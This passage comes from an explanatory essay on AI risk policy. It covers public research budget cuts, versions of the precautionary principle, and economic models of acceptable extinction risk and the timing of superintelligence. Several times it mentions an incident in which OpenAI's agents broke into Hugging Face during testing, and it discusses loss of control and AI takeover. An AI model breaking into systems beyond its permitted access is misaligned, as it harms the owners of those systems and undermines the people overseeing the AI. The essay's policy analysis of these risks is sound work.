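| Defense Department, including its research agency DARPA | $855 million | $427 million |
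| Department of Energy | $646 million | $323 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $56 million | $28 million |
| All others | $481 million | $240 million |

The largest loss would be in medical research, which has little to do with whether an AI system escapes human control. Universities would bear most of NSF's loss. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, $445 million would support about 4,450 students, some of whom would have gone on to work on safety, either at companies or as independent critics of those companies.

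The smallest of the named cuts might matter most for managing catastrophic risk. It would halve AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops ways to measure and test AI systems. Regulators need those tests to judge a company's safety case. The cut would save $28 million, which the five companies spend in about 16 minutes.

Other losses would take years to appear. *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* (Willett and Hoffmann, 2025) traces current products back to public research. Universities did much of the early work on neural networks with NSF grants. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public database that scientists had built over decades. DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles helped start that industry. Willett and Hoffmann are university professors in fields that depend on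 such grants, so they have a stake in continued funding. Companies also now pay for far more basic AI research than they did when that work began. But a company has little reason to spend decades building a database that its competitors can use for free.

Halving the public budget would therefore do little to slow advanced AI, and it would weaken some of the people best placed to check the companies building it.

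The boards of the big technology companies could do far more with a much smaller percentage. Moving 1% of the four companies' planned capital spending this year to safety research would provide about $7.3 billion, more than the US government spends on all AI research.

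## Applying the precautionary principle

People who want to slow or stop AI without waiting for proof of danger often appeal to the precautionary principle. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to environmental problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution. It now has more than twenty definitions, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares them by how strict they are.

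The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This is a weak form of the principle, since a measure must still be worth its cost and the text does not specify who has to prove what.

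The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in January 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established the causes. It doesn't mention cost, and it puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity". In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, went further in testimony to the US Senate about human cloning. In his version, governments should prevent a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

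None of these texts is about AI. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle now also covers public health and dangerous technologies in general.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

Any version of the principle specifies how bad the threatened harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what remedy follows.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | Likely result for advanced AI |
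|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Cost-effective measures | Testing and incident reports; a halt only if it is worth its cost |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Causes not fully established | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the developer | No release until the developer makes a convincing safety case |
| Blackwelder | Significant damage | Uncertainty about its nature or likelihood | A ban until science rules the damage out | A halt with no foreseeable end |

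Changing one part of the precautionary principle, such as how much evidence it requires, can change whether it applies to a risk. If a plausible argument is enough, the principle already applied to loss of control of AI in 2015. If it requires a real incident, it has applied since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If it requires a disaster on the scale people fear, it doesn't apply, and by the time it did, it would be too late to prevent that disaster.

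The definition of harm matters just as much. A rule limited to existential risks would not cover an engineered disease that killed ten million people. Remedies also differ, and the same harm and evidence might justify requiring companies to report escaped AI agents, which would burden them little, but not a worldwide halt to AI development. Two legislators who both support "precaution" on AI may therefore vote differently on the same bill.

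Putting the burden of proof on developers is normal in medicine. In the United States, a drug company must test a new drug extensively before selling it. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the think tank AEI, gives this as an example of precaution. But AEI argues that generative AI needs rules for specific applications instead of one general regime. A drug company tests a drug at a known dose for a known disease, whereas people use a language model for almost anything.

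Blackwelder's standard of proof is a bigger problem. No number of successful trials can prove that a failure will never happen, so a law requiring such proof would be a permanent ban, even if that was not the intent.

Opponents of precaution have their own extreme principle. Under ITIF's 2019 "innovation principle", speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto describes it as a mirror image of Blackwelder's rule, which treats uncertainty as a reason to stop.

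### When every option is risky

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A company that releases a model for biology research might help someone make a pathogen. If it holds the model back, patients might die of diseases that the model would have helped cure. Nobody can rule out either risk to human health, so a rule against taking such risks forbids both choices.

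Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* has a simpler example. Some paper mills bleach with chlorine, which produces toxic dioxins. Suppose they could switch at no cost to a new bleach that is probably safer, but whose byproducts nobody has studied. Under a simple precautionary rule, the mills would have to assume the worst about the new bleach, so they would keep using chlorine and producing dioxins.

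Sunstein suspects that people overlook this problem because they feel losses more strongly than gains and tend to trust whatever seems natural. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, applies his criticisms to AI but also describes a bias in the other direction. People may give too little weight to a future loss of control because it is hypothetical, while the profits from selling an AI product today are concrete. These biases could explain why people hold the views they do about AI, but they aren't evidence about how dangerous it is.

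One reply is that the objection is strongest against all-or-nothing decisions. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly describes the charge that precaution paralyses decision-making as most relevant when officials use the principle for high-level "yes or no" choices. A regulator choosing between several tests or waiting periods has more options than yes or no.

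The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a fuller reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He wants remedies to be proportionate, which he says requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that justifies a remedy must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the remedies that pass this test, the less costly ones are better.

It is hard to justify a worldwide halt to AI development while applying the precautionary principle consistently. If a plausible argument about catastrophe is enough to justify the halt, then plausible arguments about the halt's own dangers count too. For example, enforcing it might require surveillance that later governments abuse, or a pandemic might arrive that better AI could have stopped. A higher standard of evidence could exclude those dangers, but it might also exclude loss of control. Embedded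 evaluators are much easier to justify, since it is hard to think of a catastrophe they would cause.

Precautions sometimes create new hazards. Kaivanto gives the example of the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals. Some were also many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries, and they may have added to global warming. The phase-out may still have been right, but anyone judging it has to count those effects.

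Martin Peterson, another philosopher, made a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that a rule of always preferring the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome conflicts with other basic requirements of rational choice. Suppose one research programme has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would cure several diseases, while another has a 0.999% chance and would cure nothing. The rule selects the second. But most people would accept a tiny increase in risk for a large enough benefit, and Peterson's requirements include a condition of that kind.

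Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson had misstated the principle, and that someone may reasonably refuse to trade some harms against ordinary benefits. But a person who will not accept any increase in the chance of extinction, however small, would have to oppose a great deal of ordinary research. The Rio version avoids this problem because it allows trade-offs.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

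Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to possible catastrophes, regulators should look at the worst case for each option and eliminate the worst of these. They should also consider costs and any catastrophe the precaution itself might cause.

Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is called maximin. As a general habit it would be absurd, since the worst result of crossing a road is death. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, therefore tried to say when it is reasonable. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

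1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Hardly anyone could accept human extinction, so AI clearly meets the third condition. The others are harder to judge.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reliable probabilities don't exist for AI catastrophes. They write that an insurer can use records of past car accidents and a poker player can calculate exact odds, but AI risk has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues, however, that people can't avoid using probabilities.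 Someone may refuse to estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but taking the train shows that they think it is very low. Policymakers also have to choose, and their choices imply rough probabilities.

A choice can imply a probability without there being good evidence for it. Gardiner's condition is met if decision-makers have strong reason to distrust their probability estimates. They probably do, because Carlsmith's estimate could move from 1% to 40% with different guesses.

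Experts disagree about whether an AI takeover is realistic. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, says AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sensibly recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe. On that approach, the Hugging Face incident makes the comparison with aliens unfair, although the case for the later steps to a permanent takeover still rests on argument.

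The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner's condition requires people to care "relatively little" about the gains they would give up, but a patient with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about a cure. Supporters of a halt could reply that without such cures, people would be no worse off than they are today, whereas extinction would end every hope of a cure along with everything else. This shows that extinction is worse, but not that cures for major diseases are fairly unimportant, as the condition requires.

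A permanent halt to advanced AI therefore fails the condition, at least if such systems would produce the cures. A ban on agents that copy themselves onto other people's computers passes, because medicine doesn't need them. A delay of a few months for safety tests falls in between, because existing models would keep working but some patients might die before a treatment arrived.

Maximin also gives a country no reason to prefer either stopping or continuing AI development, because a careless developer elsewhere could still cause extinction if the country stopped. The worst case is the same either way, even if stopping would make extinction much less likely. A legislator has to go back to probabilities to choose between the two options.

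### Comparing the two errors

A simple way to use probabilities is to compare the harm of allowing a dangerous system with the harm of restricting a safe one. Suppose allowing a dangerous system does 99 units of harm and restricting a safe one does 1. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected harm is 99 × *p* from allowing it and 1 × (1 − *p*) from restricting it. These are equal when *p* is 1%, so restriction is the better choice above that.

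This assumes the restriction always works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, it saves 49.5 on average when the danger is real, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

| How often the restriction prevents the harm | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| Always | 1% |
| Half the time | 2% |
| One time in 10 | 9% |
| One time in 100 | 50% |

A restriction that almost never works is hard to justify even against a terrible danger, and one that makes the danger worse cannot be justified however likely the danger is.

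The numbers 99 and 1 are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Someone who thinks extinction is a billion times worse than a needless restriction gets a threshold of one in a billion, and could then justify restricting almost anything with a frightening enough story. Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle, but is wary of such results. He wants government agencies that rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses to defend their decisions in words as well as numbers.

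Kaivanto's scheme also accounts for the quality of the evidence. If a regulator gives every AI system a danger score, dangerous systems will tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups will overlap, so any cut-off will restrict some safe systems and let some dangerous ones through. The best cut-off depends on how likely a system was to be dangerous before it was scored, how harmful each kind of error is, and how well the score separates the two groups.

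The next table keeps the costs at 99 and 1. It assumes that scores in the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart for the weak test and two standard deviations apart for the strong test.

| Chance of danger before the test | Best policy with a weak test | Best policy with a strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Restrict nearly everything | Restrict 98% of dangerous systems and 56% of safe ones |
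| 1% | Restrict 60% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones | Restrict 84% of dangerous systems and 16% of safe ones |
| 0.1% | Allow nearly everything | Restrict 44% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones |

With a weak test and a 9% chance of danger, fewer than one safe system in 100,000 would score low enough to pass. There is no point in waiting for the score, so the regulator should stop the system now, provided the benefits of stopping it exceed the costs. With a weak test and a 0.1% chance of danger, there is also no point in waiting, and the regulator should let the system go ahead. In the other cases, the result could change the decision, so Kaivanto advises waiting and monitoring.

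Weak evidence pushes people towards extremes. Kaivanto points out that if part of the public doesn't trust the science at all, even a small disagreement about costs is enough to split that group into one camp that wants to shut AI down and another that wants no limits. Better tests would improve decisions even if nobody changed their mind about the costs.

However, the scheme is hard to apply to the most important systems. It suits a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale under official supervision. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024, and it can probably list most of the ways such a device might fail. Kaivanto thinks nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because its possible uses and misuses are open-ended. Opposing groups would also dispute every number the scheme needs.

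### Keeping options open

Waiting makes sense only if the decision-maker can still act afterwards. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a wilderness while people are still learning what it is worth. Preserving it leaves people free to develop it later, whereas they can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, often called option value, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

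Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model. Publishing has a value of 100 if the model is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now has an expected value of 50 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400). If the company waits a year, research will show whether the model is dangerous. The delay reduces the value of publishing a safe model to 80, but the company never publishes a dangerous one. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 72 (0.9 × 80), which is 22 more than publishing now.

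If the company learns nothing during the year and publishes anyway, the expected value falls to 32. Waiting is better only if the research would identify more than 45% of dangerous models, assuming it never misidentifies a safe one as dangerous. The OECD similarly distinguishes prevention, which manages a risk, from precaution, which manages the wait for better scientific information. This argument gives little support to a pause without a research plan.

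Both sides of the AI debate say that irreversibility supports them. Those who favour restriction point out that nobody can recall published weights or bring back an extinct species, including our own. Those who favour development reply that the deaths of patients waiting for a cure are also irreversible. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's further worry that people will become so cautious that they never build AGI. He thinks this is unlikely but possible, and would consider it a tragedy.

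Delaying a technology and publishing a dangerous model are irreversible in different ways. Deaths during a delay are permanent and count against waiting. But after a one-year delay people can still build the technology, whereas publishing a dangerous model removes the choice to keep it private. Arrow and Fisher's argument is about preserving choices, so it favours a short delay over publication. It would also count against a restriction that nobody could later lift.

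Katja Grace, a co-founder of the survey group AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that a stop to AI development would last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this fear to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so useful, people will not forget about it.

Some of the powers governments have taken in response to new technologies were later removed, while others lasted. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but courts and later administrations largely removed the restrictions. The FBI still has surveillance powers it gained after terrorists began using dynamite. A legislator who wants to restrict AI now and keep the option of lifting the restriction later could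 give it an expiry date, so that it ends unless the legislature votes to renew it.

### Restriction or resilience

Grace also argues that failing to stop dangerous AI soon would be a far worse mistake than stopping AI too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" by comparison. She thinks even badly designed rules would do little harm, because they would mostly slow development.

Grace thinks missing a danger would be far worse than imposing a needless restriction, so even a low probability of danger justifies acting. Her post gives no figures, but the comparison is convincing if the choice is between a few years' delay and extinction. It is much less convincing if a bad rule has effects other than slowing AI down.

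Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they argue that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI behaves like a normal technology. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer independent researchers would have the access they need to study safety. And if a model's weights leaked, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have little other protection.

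This objection is about how well restrictions work, so it applies however bad a catastrophe would be. If a restriction makes a catastrophe more likely, then the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against the restriction. Grace's argument depends on the assumption that restrictions reduce the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

They also object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They propose resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also support open model releases, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder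 to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. The tools became an important part of computer security because defenders used them too, often with better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

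They accept that the transition will not be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and governments have invested too little in protecting them. They concede that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they think restrictions can delay wide access by only a few months, because open models are close behind. To gain more time, governments would have to control open models, approve each release and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel.

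Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. A hospital can restore its files after an attack, and a health service can prepare for a pandemic without knowing who might start it. But people can recover only if they are still in charge and have time to respond, and a takeover by AI systems would remove both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor have less need to answer this objection because they reject the idea of a rapid jump to superintelligence, so their case depends on that forecast being right. OpenAI's reports of agents completing more research tasks are evidence against the forecast, though the agents' poor results in open-ended research support it.

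Officials may have to act before they know which forecast is right. FAS's 2026 report *Converging Risks* examines AI both as a normal technology and as a route to systems that people may be unable to control, and it expects policymakers to decide under uncertainty. Some measures would be useful on either view, such as screening DNA orders and paying experts to find and fix flaws in hospital software. If a restriction gains only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments should use them for this kind of work.

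## Weighing risk against benefit in numbers

The threshold for restricting AI rested on invented figures for the harm of each error. Several researchers have tried to improve on this by using estimates of how much people gain from economic growth, how much they pay to avoid small risks of death, and how many die while AI is delayed. They use these estimates to calculate how much risk to accept, how much to spend on reducing it, and when to go ahead.

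### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI system that raises everyone's income by 10% each year it runs. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance that it kills everyone, a figure Jones says he made up.

He then needs a value for a year of life. Estimates for the United States put it at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the system for another year therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. They should stop running the system when the multiple reaches ten, because the cost is then also 10%.

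How long people would choose to run the system depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under a common assumption called log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. They would then run the system for 40 years, until they were 55 times richer, and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

Other common assumptions put a ceiling on well-being. Suppose death scores 0, an average American's life today scores 6, and a life with infinite income scores only 7. People should then stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4%. With a ceiling of 6.5, they should stop after about two and a half years, when it reaches 2%.

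The one-in-three result is also sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year (12%) exceeds the gain (10%), so nobody should start, even under log utility.

Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises income growth from 2% to 10% a year. Without AI, 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

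| Value of extra income | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Ceiling of 7 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Ceiling of 6.5 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Slides that Jones presented in July 2025 give "2% or less" for both lower rows, but the 2023 figures support that only for the last row.

Halving the death rate matters so much because the value of longer life has no upper limit in this model. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, plus the 1% chance of dying, for a total of 2%. If the death rate halves, the total falls to 1.5%, and the future becomes a third more valuable. That gain justifies a 25% risk of losing everything, since 75% of four-thirds is one. Extra income adds only a percentage point or two to the acceptable risk in the last row. If extra income loses its value quickly, the case for a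 big gamble depends almost entirely on medicine. A legislator who hears that AI is worth a large risk should therefore ask how good the evidence for the cures is.

Jones leaves out safety research, though such research might make it better to wait. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, finds that a pause is best in some cases.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

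In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a saved life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. That figure comes from the extra pay people want for taking small risks, and nobody would accept it for certain death. If workers each want an extra $1,000 for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death.

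At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output when facing a 0.3% risk of death, though he doubts that 4% was the ideal amount.

But $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that, so Jones's model also accounts for how well the spending works. In his central case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and half of that risk would remain however much was spent. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other values. The best amount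 was at least 1% of output in 65% of them and nothing in 33%, and it averaged 8.1% overall. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

He also finds that the best spending is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income (0.6). In the central case the product is 3, so spending would not be worthwhile if it were only a fifth as effective.

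However, the figures don't support the central result. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to include the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten.

When the cost of all ten years is counted, the best amount to spend in the central case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%, and at a starting risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of output a year. The claim that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios is therefore unreliable. The simpler calculation still gives an upper limit, but the right amount below that limit depends on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it.

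Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a more favourable answer by looking for cheap measures. Their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Safety research and governance for AI might take up to $10 billion of that. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

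1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The package would still pay for itself if it lowered the risk by just over 0.06 points.

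The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. The estimate also implies that each dollar removes roughly 20 times as much risk as in Jones's central case, which explains most of the difference between the two answers. A funder can't resolve that difference by arguing about the value of life, since both calculations use similar figures for it.

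### When to go ahead

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much bigger medical gain than Jones, because he supposes that superintelligence could stop people from ageing. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If their yearly risk of death were about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, they would live another 1,400 years on average.

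Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, and that people would live another 1,400 years on average if it succeeds and 40 without it. The average life expectancy after launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

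In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
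| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The top right cell follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average. In the rest of the table, waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when another year would lower the risk by less than the share of people who die in that year.

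Bostrom's model overstates the share of people who die each year. It gives everyone the same constant chance of dying and an average of 40 more years to live, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, using the real death rate raises the best wait before launch from 2.6 years to about 4.4 and lowers the risk left at launch from 3.4% to about 1%.

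Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. Take a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Simple timing model | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before | 8.4 years |

Under the last set of assumptions, the best moment to launch still comes with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

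Bostrom's most detailed models split the wait into two phases. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker ones, and safety progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can test it before anyone deploys it widely. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows.

In one scenario, where such a system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, they would do best to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests whose results can change the launch date. In a similar scenario, these tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from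 15.1% to 11.5%.

The first half of this advice depends on the assumed burst of progress at the end. If researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker systems, there is much less reason to hurry. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

The second half needs a developer that can stop. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, and a race to the harbour could use them up.

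Bostrom is more worried about other kinds of pause. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when pausing would help more. A ban with a military exemption could move the work into secret programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

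### What a year's delay has to achieve

Each year, 0.75% of humanity dies. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, but a catastrophe would kill everyone. A one-year delay would then reduce expected deaths if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by more than 7 points.

| Assumption | Break-even for one year's delay |
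|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| There is a 10% chance that AI would prevent every death, and otherwise it prevents none | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents no deaths but makes life twice as good | 1.25 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and future generations matter as much in total as everyone alive now | 0.38 points |
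| The same, but future generations matter 99 times as much | 0.0075 points |

The fourth row is higher because a delay affects everyone, including people who would live through it. Someone with 40 years left would have the equivalent of 80 years at today's quality of life if AI arrived now, and 79 if it arrived a year later. They would lose one-eightieth as much from the delay as from a catastrophe.

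The break-even falls if AI might not provide the cures at all, or if ordinary medicine would have found them anyway. New treatments also need trials and take years to reach most patients, but this doesn't lower the break-even, because delaying AI by a year would still postpone the treatments by a year.

Counting future generations can completely change the answer. In 2013 Bostrom himself calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, a claim Häggström recalls with some unease in *Full speed ahead!*. A year's delay leads to at most 62 million deaths, so on that view even such a tiny reduction in risk would justify the delay.

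Jones finds what looks like the opposite. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% in the case with infinite income, halved death rates and a ceiling of 7. It rises because his model compares building AI now with never building it, and never building it would deny many future generations longer lives. Without the medical gain, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. Concern for future generations can therefore favour building AI eventually and still favour waiting, since they would lose very little from a short delay.

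The test applies to the delay in AI's benefits, which may be much shorter than the announced pause. If the benefits slip by only the two or three days that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's training delay, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. But a delay that short gives safety researchers very little extra time, unless the company moves people to safety work.

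### Whether people would accept the gamble

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom counts only people's own remaining years, when people also care about their grandchildren and humanity's future. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but his adjustment for this would lower the 97% limit in the simple gamble only to about 93%. In comments under the paper's online version, he adds that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but thinks it may be part of a better one. Häggström considers this kind of disclaimer too convenient, because policymakers may remember the conclusion without its condition.

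The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones admits that many people would disagree. By the logic of the 97% limit, a medical programme that was certain to kill 96% of humanity would be acceptable if the other 4% then lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve it. Someone who cares about humanity's survival should think a 96% chance that everyone dies is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

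Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. This is a strong objection to a company that takes the risk on everyone's behalf, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, because a dying patient who wants to take the chance hasn't agreed to a delay either. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people, so any single date will go against somebody's interests.

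Shulman and Thornley give a different reason for limiting the role of future generations in government decisions. If a government gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations, it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut medical care and pensions to pay for underground colonies. Voters would not support this for long. Shulman and Thornley recommend relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already justifies much more spending on safety than governments now provide.

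### Losses with no upper limit

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also fail. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change known as the dismal theorem. It applies when the probability of very bad outcomes falls more slowly than their harm grows.

If each possible loss in a series is ten times as bad as the one before but a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything it had for a little protection. If each loss were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, it would add half as much, and the total would be finite.

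Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities must fall slowly enough as losses grow, and people's distress must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible, because people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. Weitzman himself said that capping the loss would make the total finite, but that the result would then depend heavily on where the analyst set the cap.

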